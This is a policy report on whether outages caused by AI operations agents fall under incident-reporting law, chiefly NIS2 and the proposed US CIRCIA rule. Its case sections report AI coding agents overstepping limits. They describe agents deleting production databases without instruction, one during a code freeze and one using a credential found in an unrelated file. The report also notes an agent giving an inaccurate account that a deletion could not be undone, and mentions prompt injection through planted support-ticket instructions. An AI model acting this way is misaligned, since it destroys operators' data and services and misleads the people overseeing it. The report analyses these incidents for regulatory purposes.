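# Should outages caused by AI agents in critical digital infrastructure be reported to regulators?

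## AI agents, outages and incident notification: the basics

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in other systems, such as running commands, with little or no human approval of each step. Cloud providers, banks and other organisations with large computer systems have begun to use agents to keep their services running, and an agent that can repair a live system can usually also take it down. Incident notification means telling a public authority when a service has failed or come under attack, and in many sectors it is a legal duty. The duty normally falls on the organisation that runs the affected service, known as the operator, whether or not it built the agent. Whether the duty covers an outage caused by an agent depends partly on what the operator allowed the agent to do and partly on what kind of event the rule covers.

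### What an operations agent does

Azure SRE Agent, which Microsoft offers to customers of its Azure cloud, is a typical example. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.) Microsoft describes how it handles a 3:47 a.m. alert that an application is running short of memory. The agent acknowledges the alert, checks the monitoring data and finds that memory use has climbed for two hours to 94%. It checks whether anyone has recently deployed new code, finds that nobody has, and retrieves a record of an earlier incident in which a restart cleared the same symptom. It recommends a restart, carries it out, confirms that memory use has fallen to 42%, and marks the incident resolved.

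A restart is a mild fix, but even a correct one can interrupt a service for 30 to 60 seconds. The same agent can run nearly any command available to a human administrator in Azure's command-line tool, so it can also resize machines, rewrite configurations and change who has access to what. It can start the automated pipelines that put new code into service. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a similar product that it says can pass instructions for a code change to a second agent, which writes the code. Microsoft blocks its agent from some actions outright, including delete commands and anything that touches the store of passwords and keys. Within those limits, the agent chooses its action based on the evidence it finds, whereas a script runs the same action every time, so people can list the actions the agent is allowed to take but can't know in advance which ones it will take.

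Permissions set that outer limit. An agent signs in under its own identity, as an employee does, and an administrator assigns rights to that identity. Microsoft's agent starts with read-only rights. An administrator can then let it make changes to a single resource, a group of resources, or everything in a subscription, though Microsoft recommends the last only for development and testing. If the agent lacks a right it needs, it can ask an administrator to lend it theirs for one operation. The AWS documentation, which Classmethod's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* quotes, calls the agent's permissions a "ceiling" on what it could ever do in a customer's account, and each action also needs a person's approval.

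Approval is a separate control, and Microsoft's *Run modes* describes two settings for it. In review mode, the agent proposes a change to the infrastructure and waits for a person to click Approve or Deny. In autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends review mode for incidents in production, meaning the live systems that customers use. But the same page lists autonomous mode as the default for incident response plans, where an earlier version listed review mode. If an operator grants write permissions and sets up such a plan without changing the default, the agent changes live systems without anyone checking first.

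Review mode also blurs the definition of an agent. The software chooses and executes the command, but a person has approved the one step that changes anything. That approval may add very little if the engineer has just woken up and sees a plausible summary above an Approve button. An outage that followed such an approval would fall under a reporting rule that covered every command an agent executes, but not under one limited to unapproved actions.

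It is hard to establish how common the more powerful settings are. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) ranks operations systems by the most powerful action each takes without a new human decision. Its scale starts with tools that only score data, followed by "copilots" that advise, investigators that can read but not write, supervised operators that carry out approved actions, and closed-loop systems that carry out pre-approved, reversible actions on their own. Of the 22 systems audited, 14 were copilots, six were read-only investigators and two could make changes. Most of these are research systems, and the commercial products described above already go further. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research review, counts four agent systems with reported production use, and each report comes from the operator that built the agent.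 It also describes a testbed experiment on a 5G core network in which access to tools raised the agents' average success rate at fixing faults from 10.9% to 61.1%. This gives operators a good reason to give agents control, though agents with tools still failed in nearly four out of ten attempts.

### Outages, and how they spread

Availability is whether users can use a service when they want to. Engineers usually state it as a share of time. A target of 99.9% over a 30-day month allows about 43 minutes of failure. An outage is a period in which some or all users cannot use the service properly or at all. Critical digital infrastructure means the cloud, data-centre, network, domain-name and payment systems on which many other services depend. An outage at one company can therefore disrupt many others.

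AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an October 2025 outage in unusual detail. The domain name system, or DNS, is the directory that computers use to turn a name into a machine's address. Shortly before midnight, Pacific time, two copies of a program that maintains AWS's DNS records interfered with each other. One copy, which was delayed, overwrote a new plan for the records with an old one, and the other then deleted the old plan during a routine clean-up. That left an empty entry for DynamoDB, a database service, in the company's Northern Virginia region, and programs that needed the database could no longer find it.

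Engineers restored the directory entry in under three hours, but by then the failure had spread to other systems. The system that manages AWS's physical servers relied on the database, so customers could not start new virtual servers. When the database returned, the backlog of work overwhelmed that system. Delays in network configuration then made healthy machines fail their health checks. People who called companies that use Amazon's call-centre service heard busy tones or silence. The event lasted about fourteen and a half hours, and TechInformed listed Lloyds bank, the payment app Venmo, Coinbase, Zoom and Signal among the services it knocked offline. The programs at fault were conventional automation, not AI agents, but an agent with permission to edit the same records could leave the same empty entry.

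One fault thus caused outages at many operators, including AWS and Lloyds. Each may have had to file a report, but only AWS was in a position to know the cause. Problems can spread through payment systems in a similar way. A software fault at JPMorgan Chase in November 2026 delayed payments involving other institutions, according to Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* (2026).

An agent-caused outage is a loss of service in which an AI agent's action was a necessary link in the chain of causes. That action may not be the root cause, which Zhao and colleagues define as the earliest condition in the investigated chain on which an operator could have acted. They allow that an incident may have several root causes. Suppose an administrator gives an agent rights over all of a company's databases when it needs rights over only one, and the agent restarts the wrong one. The outage is agent-caused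 because it would not have happened without the restart, but the root cause under Zhao and colleagues' definition is the excessive permission. An operator could therefore accurately report the root cause as "access rights set too broadly" without mentioning the agent.

### How incident notification works

The NIS2 directive, the European Union's general cybersecurity law (European Union, 2022), follows the usual pattern. An operator in a covered sector must report a "significant incident" to its country's computer security incident response team (CSIRT) or, in some countries, to the authority that supervises it. The developer, the company that built the AI model or agent, has no such duty unless it also runs a covered service and that service fails.

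Notification comes in stages because operators know little at first. AWS's engineers took 50 minutes to trace the October failure to DNS, and then still had to explain why the DNS entry was empty. Under NIS2, operators must send an early warning within a day. It need only alert the authority to the incident, let the operator ask for help, and flag any suspicion of a malicious act and any likely cross-border effect. A fuller notice, due within three days, gives a first assessment of severity and impact. The final report follows about a month later, with a detailed description of the incident, its likely root cause and the measures taken.

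According to the directive's preamble, fast reports limit the spread of an incident and let operators seek assistance, while later, more detailed reports are meant for learning lessons. The response team should answer an early warning within 24 hours where possible, with operational advice if the operator wants it. Response teams also alert other operators that may be exposed. Supervisors use the reports to learn how well a company manages its risks. Every three months, national contact points send anonymised, aggregated data to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which can look for patterns that no single operator would see.

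An agent's involvement matters more to some of these than to others. A team restoring a database mostly needs to know what has broken. The agent may matter a great deal for warning others, since many operators may run the same product with the same default settings. It also matters for learning. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend adverse event reporting for AI, arguing that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm, so governments need a way to find out what happens once systems are in use.

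The directive addresses some of the drawbacks of reporting. Member states must ensure that the duty does not pull staff away from fixing the incident, and notifying alone must not increase the operator's liability. The directive also lets operators voluntarily report near misses, which are events that could have caused an outage but were stopped or reversed in time. A destructive command that an agent proposed and an engineer refused would arguably be a near miss.

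### Telling a regulator and telling the public

A report to a regulator is not a public document. Under NIS2, authorities that pass on details of an incident must protect the operator's commercial interests and keep the information it provided confidential. The public learns of the incident only if someone separately decides to disclose it. An authority may inform the public, or order the operator to do so, if public awareness would help prevent or handle an incident or if disclosure is otherwise in the public interest. It must consult the operator first.

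Notifying customers is a separate obligation with a narrower aim. Where appropriate, an operator must tell its customers about a significant incident that is likely to affect their service. A bank that relies on a cloud provider needs to know that the database is down, and perhaps when it will be back, but it may not learn the cause.

Companies also publish voluntary post-mortems, such as the AWS account of the DynamoDB outage. AWS says it will publish a summary when an issue has "broad and significant customer impact" and meets one of several further conditions, such as the failure of a "significant percentage" of certain requests, but it gives no figures for "significant". It lists 18 summaries from April 2011 to October 2025. Post-mortems can be franker and more technical than anything a regulator publishes, but the company chooses which events qualify and how to describe the cause, and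 no outsider checks the result.

In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, US air traffic and several large banks within days of each other. *Wait, Why Did Every Major Bank Just Go Down?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes widespread speculation that AI was to blame. Microsoft said its AI had played no part in its outage, and Chase blamed a technical bug for its own. Both statements may well be correct, but readers had only the companies' word for them. A confidential report would have given a regulator something to check, but readers would still have had to rely on the companies' statements.

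### Rules about effects and rules about authority

Every notification rule has a trigger, the kind of event it covers, and a threshold, the size of effect above which the operator must report. For outages caused by AI agents, the first question is whether the trigger covers them, because if it doesn't, the rule doesn't require a report however large the outage is.

Under a cause-neutral rule, operators must report an incident based on its effect, whether it was caused by an attack, an error or a fault. NIS2 takes this approach, defining an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, regardless of cause. An operator must state in its early warning whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act, but it must send the warning either way.

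An unauthorised-act rule requires a report only if someone or something acted without lawful authority. The leading example is the proposed US rule under CIRCIA, the incident-reporting act of 2022. *CIRCIA Draft Regulations* (2024), from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines a cyber incident as an occurrence that actually jeopardises information or an information system "without lawful authority". Operators do not yet have to follow the rule, which was still awaiting White House review in November 2026, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

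An agent might restart the wrong database using rights its operator gave it. Under a cause-neutral rule, the operator must report the outage if its effect is large enough. An unauthorised-act rule may not apply, because it is hard to identify an unauthorised act. If instead an attacker plants false instructions in a support ticket, and the agent reads them and shuts the database down, both kinds of rule apply. The case is less clear when an operator tells an agent to work only on test systems, but the agent's credentials also give it access to live systems and it changes one. A cause-neutral rule still requires a report if the effect is large enough. Whether an unauthorised-act rule applies depends on whether authority comes from the agent's credentials, which allowed the change, or from its instructions, which forbade it.

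Cause-neutral rules are not necessarily better. They cover failed disks and botched upgrades along with everything else, so only the threshold limits which incidents must be reported. An agency that mainly defends against attackers may reasonably want a narrower range of reports.

### Three questions in one

Whether operators should report agent-caused outages to regulators involves three questions. The first is whether the outage is already reportable. This depends on the triggers and thresholds that apply to the operator, so a cloud provider and a bank may have different duties to report the same failure. The second is whether the report would reveal the agent's part, which depends on what the form requires and how the operator describes the cause. The third is whether the law should require more than it does now.

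The answer to the third question depends on the answers to the other two, which determine what would need to change. If no rule covers the outage, legislators would have to widen a reporting trigger or create a new duty to report. If the operator already files a report but doesn't mention the agent, adding a line to the existing form might be enough.

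## Establishing whether an agent caused the outage

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending, stopped working in one region in mainland China for about 13 hours. Two months later the Financial Times attributed the outage to an AI agent, and Amazon blamed an employee's access rights. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) records both versions. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, so the case is useful for working out when an agent has caused an outage.

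### The Cost Explorer outage

Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarises a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. According to those people, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and the agent determined that it needed to "delete and recreate the environment". Doing so is a common way to fix a messy test environment, and is harmless if nobody is using it. Several Amazon employees told the newspaper that AI tools had been at the centre of at least one other recent disruption. A senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

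Amazon replied around February 20, 2026 (Quinn, 2026, *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*). It called the interruption "brief", without giving a duration, and attributed it to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Amazon said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions, did not affect computing, storage or databases, and prompted no customer inquiries. It called the claim of a second event "entirely false".

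Amazon told the newspaper, in comments quoted by Engadget, that Kiro "requests authorization before taking any action" by default, but that the employee had "broader permissions than expected". It said it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved". The Verge, in an extract carried by Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, adds that Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change. This time it had the permissions of the engineer operating it, which were too broad.

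The most natural reading of the combined evidence is that an engineer with excessive rights gave Kiro a task, and Kiro used those rights to delete a live environment without the usual sign-off. Amazon's published statement does not deny that Kiro carried out the deletion. The dispute is about which part of the sequence should be called the cause. An incident record can easily settle that question by accident. The written description in the AI Incident Database gives both sides, but an automatic classifier has entered "AI" as the main cause.

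### User error or AI error?

Amazon's "user error" defence rules out its AI agent, Kiro, as a cause only if the agent's action was not necessary for the outage. Investigators can test this by considering separately what would have happened without the excess permission and what would have happened without the agent.

Without the excess permission, Kiro would have needed two people to approve the change. They might have approved it without checking carefully, but a reviewer who noticed that the command would delete a live service would presumably have refused. So the permission was very probably necessary for the outage, and Amazon is right to cite it.

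Without the agent, an engineer with the same excessive rights would have done the job by hand. Amazon says the same issue "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". That is true, but the test is whether the outage would have occurred without the agent. To clear the agent, Amazon would have to show that the engineer would probably have deleted the environment anyway, perhaps because the team's written procedure called for it or because the engineer had told Kiro to delete it. Amazon could use the instructions given to Kiro and the log of its commands to show this, but it has published neither. On the public evidence, the outage probably needed both the agent and the excessive rights, which makes it agent-caused even if those rights were also the root cause.

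Whether Kiro caused the outage depends on what would have happened if something else had done its job, not just on whether the outage would have happened without it. The outage also needed electricity and the engineer's laptop, and nobody speaks of laptop-caused outages. A better objection than Amazon's is therefore that if Kiro is a tool like any other, naming it adds nothing. But the outage would still have happened if the engineer had used a different laptop. It probably wouldn't have happened if a competent engineer had done the task by hand, because someone would have had to choose to delete a live service. According to the Financial Times, Kiro had a goal and, unlike a script, selected deletion as the way to reach it.

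Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to production, a remedy that fits its own view of what happened and restrains both careless engineers and agents. That may well be the right fix, but it doesn't show that the failure had only one cause. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of 487 records of agent failures and demonstrated attacks, treats agent failures as system failures, in which a model's behaviour combines with credentials, access to tools and delegated authority. On that view, "user error" and "AI error" can both contribute to the same failure, so an investigator who has found one still has to look for the other.

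### Deleted databases

In several other cases, nobody seriously disputes that the agent caused the outage. The companies are much smaller than Amazon, and most of them publicly described the incidents themselves.

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes three incidents. In one, in July 2025, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an agent from the coding platform Replit. The agent deleted the application's production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. In another, in February 2026, an agent was moving the infrastructure of DataTalks.Club when it ran a command that destroys everything listed in a "state file". The file was out of date, and the command removed the production database and its automated snapshots. The data was recovered a day later from a copy that AWS support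 held internally.

PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, lost its database on April 24, 2026. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when it encountered a credential that did not match. It found another in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the live database and its backups, and deleting it took nine seconds. The next morning, when customers of the rental firms arrived to collect cars, the firms had no record of who they were.

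Crane blames Cursor for guardrails that failed, and Railway for accepting such a destructive command without confirmation. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reproduces the same command and agrees that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. Crane says that every Railway credential of this kind carried full rights, while Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed but that the sign-up process did not make clear which to pick. Either way, the credential was valid, and Railway's system ran the command as it would have run one from an engineer's script.

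Under the replacement test, the agent was clearly a necessary cause of the outage, because an engineer fixing a login problem in a test environment would have had little reason to look for another credential and delete a storage volume with it. The over-powerful credential was also necessary, as was a gap in Railway's system, which held deletions made through its website for 48 hours but carried out those sent by software at once. Railway has since applied the delay to both, and says it recovered all of the data.

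The DataTalks.Club case is less clear-cut, because an engineer who ran the same command against the same outdated file would also have destroyed the database. The agent ran the command, so the case still counts as caused by the agent unless a person had already chosen that command.

Another case, from July 2026, is reported in less detail. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's production environment for a test one and destroyed the database. Backups restored only part of the data.

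The headline quotes the agent's admission, as do several of these stories, but such admissions are weak evidence. An agent's explanation is text that a model generates after the event, and the model can get it wrong. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of 695 AI incidents, opens with the Replit agent's message that it had deleted the database "without permission". That was correct, but the same agent also told the founder that the deletion could not be rolled back, and the platform then rolled it back. At PocketOS, the command, which both companies published, establishes the cause.

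Reported durations need the same care. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident monitor, reports a 30-hour outage. In Crane's account, 30 hours had passed when he wrote, and Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. By then PocketOS was running again on a three-month-old backup. Customers were therefore completely without the service for less than 30 hours, though they may have been unable to use it properly for longer.

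Failures of this kind, with valid access and no attacker, are a large share of those that researchers have collected. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) assigns a root cause to each of 199 agent incidents. The largest group, 82 incidents, involves untrusted instructions, as when an attacker hides a command in text that the agent reads. The next three groups involve no planted instructions:

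- 27 incidents of unchecked authority, where a person would have needed a confirmation or a narrower scope;
- 27 in which the agent strayed outside its task;
- 25 in which it acted on the wrong target.

Together they make up 79 of the 199 incidents, or 40%. The figures are weak evidence of how often agents fail in service, because only 72 of the incidents caused real-world harm. Most of the rest are researchers' demonstrations and vendors' tests.

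### When people make the change

In the database cases, the agent itself changed the live system. AI can also contribute to an outage when people make the change, or it can be in use during an outage it did not contribute to. The possibilities fall into five types, depending on who acted.

| How AI was involved | Example | Agent-caused? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent acts on the live system | Cost Explorer, PocketOS | Yes, if the action was necessary |
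| A person follows an agent's advice | One of Amazon's retail incidents, March 2026 | No |
| AI-written code fails later | Suspected, but no operator here confirms one | Only if an agent also put the code into service |
| People rush out patches for flaws that AI found | Reportedly the NSA and bank outages, November 2026 | No, unless an agent installed the patch |
| A fault coincides with the use of an agent | A power cut while an agent is at work | No |

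Amazon's shopping website suffered four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). One lasted six hours and shut shoppers out of checkout, account details and prices. Amazon says that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon does not identify the incident, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was the six-hour one.

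The Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document about the outages. Roytburg reports that the earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter, and that someone removed the reference before the meeting at which staff were to discuss it. Whoever removed it might have been correcting a mistake or trying to keep an awkward finding out of the meeting. Amazon says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, and that the cause of the one incident with an AI tool was "unrelated to AI". The second claim is hard to reconcile with the wiki story. If the engineer would not have made the change without the tool's advice, the tool was part of the cause. But the engineer might have consulted the same outdated wiki and made the same mistake unaided.

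The outage is not agent-caused on either version, because a person took the action. But this rule excludes outages to which the person contributed very little. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how the team that runs Kiro uses an agent to diagnose alarms. In one case, an alarm went off at 2:33 a.m., and the agent posted a diagnosis and a recommended next step less than 14 minutes later. The engineer on duty typed one sentence. Almost 97% of the agent's operations only read data, and a person still makes the decision. If the recommendation were wrong and the engineer followed it, the resulting outage would not count as agent-caused, even though the engineer had contributed only one sentence.

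Whether the agent executed the command is still the better place to draw the line. Engineers take advice from AI tools all day, and proving that a particular answer led someone to act is much harder than finding out who executed a command. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* describes a case in which an agent posted an answer on an internal forum without permission, an employee acted on it, and for over two hours engineers could see data they had no right to see. Counting advice would bring in incidents like this one, which was serious but didn't take the service down. A regulator that wants to learn about bad advice can ask for those reports separately. It is simplest to count commands that an agent executes after someone clicks "Approve", since the agent carried out the action, and to record the approval as well.

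Outages caused by AI-written code can be hard to attribute because a fault can go unnoticed for months, and by the time it causes an outage, several people may have reviewed, changed and deployed the code around it. No operator mentioned here has confirmed an outage of this kind. An outage is agent-caused if an agent both wrote the code and deployed it. Applying the term to code that people reviewed and deployed would eventually extend the category to most ordinary software bugs, because AI is writing a growing share of the code that companies run.

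### The November 2026 outages

On the available evidence, AI agents caused none of the outages that hit the United States between November 12 and 17, 2026, though those outages led to the loudest public argument so far about AI and reliability.

Microsoft's Exchange Online email service failed first, on a Thursday. Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, reports that the outage lasted nearly a day and left 450 million users without email. On Friday, trouble with a router in Arkansas disrupted aircraft communications and radar data at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and airlines cancelled more than 12,000 flights. The following Monday, JPMorgan Chase customers had trouble accessing their accounts, and several applications that United Airlines pilots use went down for 30 minutes. On Tuesday, NSANet, the National Security Agency's internal network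 for classified information, also went down, but officials did not disclose for how long.

Most of the operators gave a technical cause. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) lists these causes. Besides the software bug at Chase, the FAA blamed a flood of network traffic that destabilised old equipment, and Microsoft blamed a months-old bug combined with heavier traffic and reduced server capacity. Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security secretary, suggested that AI systems able to write and change code could be contributing. Liz Fong-Jones, a technical fellow at the software company Honeycomb, disagreed, telling Walker that these were cascading failures of a kind that has existed for decades, with "nothing to do with shipping code with AI".

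A different explanation, from Washington, was that rushed security patches had caused the outages. AI models have been finding security flaws much faster than people could, and organisations have been hurrying to fix them before attackers use similar models to exploit them. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team told Forlini (2026, *'A failure of implementation'*) that botched patches were linked to the NSA outage and the "banking outages". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, gave the same explanation for the week's outages generally. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Washington Sun report that bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress much the same in private talks. The Sun's report was based on three people familiar with those talks.

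The pressure to patch is real. Stanciuc notes that Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 security flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier. According to Forlini, Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff with patching. But rushed patching would explain some of the outages better than others. It is a plausible cause for the NSA and the banks, and it is compatible with Chase's "software bug", since a hasty patch can introduce one. It is a weaker explanation for the FAA and Microsoft, because there are fairly specific technical accounts of those outages that don't obviously involve security patches.

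Even where the explanation is right, AI found the flaws, but people decided which patches to install, when to install them and how much to test them. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". That is a good reason to worry about rushed patching, but a person still makes the decision. If an agent had installed one of the patches itself and broken the network, the outage would count as caused by an agent.

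The pattern may also have been weaker than people thought. Downdetector, a site where users report problems, received nearly 6 million reports from the United States in the seven days to November 16, its highest weekly total in a year. But Walker reports only three major outages in the preceding 30 days, when five would be typical.

### Coincidence, and repairs that make things worse

The claim that an agent was present by coincidence can be correct. In October 2026 a fault in an underground cable cut power to one of Google's London data centres and disrupted cloud services for about six hours, affecting HSBC, Lloyds and Revolut among others. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) includes this outage. If an agent had been adjusting a server there when the power failed, the outage would still have happened.

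Conventional software can also delete the wrong thing. In February 2026 a clean-up program at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything. It withdrew about 1,100 blocks of internet addresses that customers had brought to the service, and the disruption lasted six hours. Haranas describes an ordinary automated job, though an agent might do something very similar. Showing that no person issued a destructive command is therefore not enough to show that an agent did. By Haranas's account, the biggest cloud outages of 2026 came mainly from software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems, which suggests that agents still cause only a small share of outages.

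The five types leave out a scenario that worries reliability engineers, in which an agent makes an outage worse while trying to fix it. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects some companies to let agents respond first when a service fails, and expects the agents to fix many of the faults. He fears that when a failure is too complicated for an agent to fix, the agent will keep trying anyway. The engineers who eventually step in would then face the original fault, the damage from the attempted repairs, and perhaps an agent still issuing commands. This is a forecast, and none of the cases above quite matches it.

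The definition can cover such a case if the investigator divides the outage by cause. Suppose a failed disk takes a service down and engineers would have restored it in 20 minutes, but an agent's repairs keep it down for three hours in total. The disk caused the first 20 minutes, and the agent caused the remaining two hours and 40 minutes, because the service would have been running by then without the agent's actions. The 20 minutes is an estimate, and the operator has an incentive to overstate it.

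Operators also need to be careful about asking an agent to find the cause. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, reports that AI is excellent at searching logs but still confuses correlation with causation when it looks for a root cause. An agent could therefore repair the wrong component, or blame the wrong one when it drafts the incident report.

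### The test outage

No documented case is quite suited to testing reporting law. Cost Explorer was down for 13 hours, but it is a tool for reviewing bills, and Amazon says nobody complained. PocketOS's customers suffered badly, but PocketOS is a small software company, not critical infrastructure. The test case is therefore a hypothetical outage in which an agent takes Kiro's reported action on a service that others depend on.

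A cloud provider runs databases for its customers as a managed service. An AI agent with valid credentials deletes and recreates the live service in one region, with no attacker involved.

| Feature | The test outage |
|---|---|
| Service | Managed database service, one EU region |
| Time down | 3 hours |
| Provider's users affected | 60,000 of 1.5 million in the EU (4%) |
| Cost to the provider | €400,000 |
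| Effect on a dependent bank | Payments lost for 2.5 hours |
| Bank's clients affected | 150,000 (12%) |
| Data lost | None |
| People hurt | None |

The two percentages have different bases. The provider counts its users, and the bank may be just one of the 60,000, while the bank counts its 1.25 million clients. Each operator has to judge the event on its own figures, so the bank may have the more serious incident even though the provider was at fault.

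This outage is substantial by industry standards but not extraordinary. Three hours is roughly four times the downtime that a 99.9% availability target allows in a month, and €400,000 over that period is about €133,000 an hour. Haranas cites a survey in which 57% of operators put the cost of their latest major outage above $100,000, and an estimate from the monitoring company New Relic that a high-impact outage costs a business $1.85 million an hour on average.

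The agent caused the test outage. The database service would have stayed up if the agent had not issued the command, and nobody else was about to delete it. The service would also have stayed up if the agent had lacked permission to delete a live service, so the provider could call the outage a permissions error, as Amazon did.

For US law, the same facts apply in a US region.

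## Checking the outage against EU rules for cloud and digital infrastructure (NIS2)

If the test outage happened in the EU, it would clearly be an "incident" under NIS2, because a service stopped working. It is less clear whether the cloud provider would have to report it. The outage affected 4% of the provider's EU users and cost €400,000, both below the reporting limits. The remaining limit concerns how long a service is "completely unavailable", and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether a failure in one region counts.

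### Does NIS2 cover the provider?

NIS2, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), applies to listed types of organisation that provide services in the EU and are at least medium-sized, which means roughly 50 or more staff, or a turnover and balance sheet both above €10 million. The list includes providers of cloud services, which the directive defines as services that give customers on-demand remote access to a "scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources". A managed database easily fits that definition, and a provider with 1.5 million EU users is almost certainly big enough. The directive would usually not cover a small software company like PocketOS, however much damage an agent did, but it does cover domain name service providers of any size.

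A cloud provider reports to the EU country where it mostly makes decisions about cybersecurity risk, which may not be the country where the service failed. If it makes those decisions outside the EU, it reports to the EU country where it runs its cybersecurity operations or, failing that, the EU country where it has the most employees. A provider with no EU establishment must appoint a representative in an EU country where it offers services.

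*NIS2 and GDPR reporting templates*, by the law firm Ropes & Gray, gives the example of a cloud provider that has to file separately with each relevant national authority. This seems to conflict with the directive's text, which places each cloud company under one country's jurisdiction. Multiple filings seem more likely for a group with several regulated subsidiaries, or for a telecoms operator, which is under the jurisdiction of every country it serves.

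The bank whose payments failed reports the outage under DORA, the EU's digital resilience regulation for finance, because sector laws that are at least as demanding as NIS2 take precedence over it.

### Was there an incident?

NIS2 defines an incident as "an event compromising the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality" of data or services. Customers could not use the database for three hours, so the outage compromised the availability of a service. The definition doesn't require an attacker, a motive or a lack of permission, so the outage is an incident even though the agent's credentials were valid.

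A provider would have a very weak argument that a cybersecurity law is not meant for its own mistakes. The preamble to the Commission's rules for applying the directive says that security measures should protect systems against "system failures, human error, malicious acts or natural phenomena". The list does not specifically mention an AI agent deleting the wrong thing, but it is hard to see how that could fall outside both "system failures" and "human error".

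### The thresholds for a significant incident

An operator only has to report a *significant* incident. Under the directive's own broad test, an incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss for the operator, or considerable damage to others. The test outage would probably qualify under this test, since it stopped a bank's payments for two and a half hours.

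For cloud providers, however, whether an incident is significant depends on the numerical limits in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024). The limits also apply to data centres, domain name services, managed service providers, online marketplaces and a few other digital businesses. The regulation took effect on November 7, 2024, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Implementing Regulation Developing NIS2 Rules for Certain Digital Service Providers*. Its preamble describes the criteria as exhaustive, though member states may set stricter rules. The bank's lost payments therefore don't make the provider's incident significant unless they push it over one of the limits. The regulation doesn't cover telecoms networks, so their operators have to apply the directive's broad wording, or national thresholds where a country has set them.

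An incident is significant if it meets any one of these criteria:

| Criterion | Limit for a cloud provider | Does the test outage meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct financial loss, actual or possible | Over €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower | Not on actual loss (€400,000), if turnover is at least €8 million |
| Service completely unavailable | Over 30 minutes | Arguable: 3 hours, but in one region |
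| Service availability limited | Over 5% of EU users or over 1 million, whichever is smaller, for over an hour | No: 4% |
| Integrity, confidentiality or authenticity of data compromised | Same share of users, or any number if the provider suspects malice | No |
| Death or considerable harm to health, actual or possible | Any | No |
| Trade secrets taken, or possibly taken | Any | No |
| Suspected malicious, unauthorised access that could cause severe disruption | Any | No |
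| Repeated smaller incidents | Combined loss above the financial limit | Not yet |

NIS2's availability criteria apply whatever caused the outage, but the rows on data and on access show that cause matters for some other incidents. If an agent mistakenly corrupts the records of 4% of a provider's users, the provider doesn't have to report it under the data criterion, because 4% is below the limit. But if the agent corrupts even one customer's records because an attacker planted instructions in a support ticket, the provider does have to report it. So when an incident damages data without taking a service down, an operator may need to find out why the agent acted before it can tell whether it must report.

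### Is a regional failure "complete"?

The database service was down for three hours, and the limit is 30 minutes. The regulation covers "a cloud computing service" that is "completely unavailable", but it doesn't specify whether a service in one region is a service in its own right. If it is, the provider must report the outage. If the service is the managed database across the whole EU, 96% of users noticed nothing, so the outage was partial and affected too few people to meet the reporting threshold.

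The wording slightly favours the EU-wide reading. The directive's definition of a cloud service includes resources "distributed across several locations", which suggests one service can span several regions. The regulation sets its data centre limits for each site, so its drafters could tie a limit to a place when they wanted to. For online marketplaces, they set a limit for a marketplace that is "completely unavailable" for more than 5% of users, but they did not do the same for cloud providers. If a total failure for a small group of users were always enough to require a report, the 5% limit for cloud services would apply to little except slowdowns and missing features.

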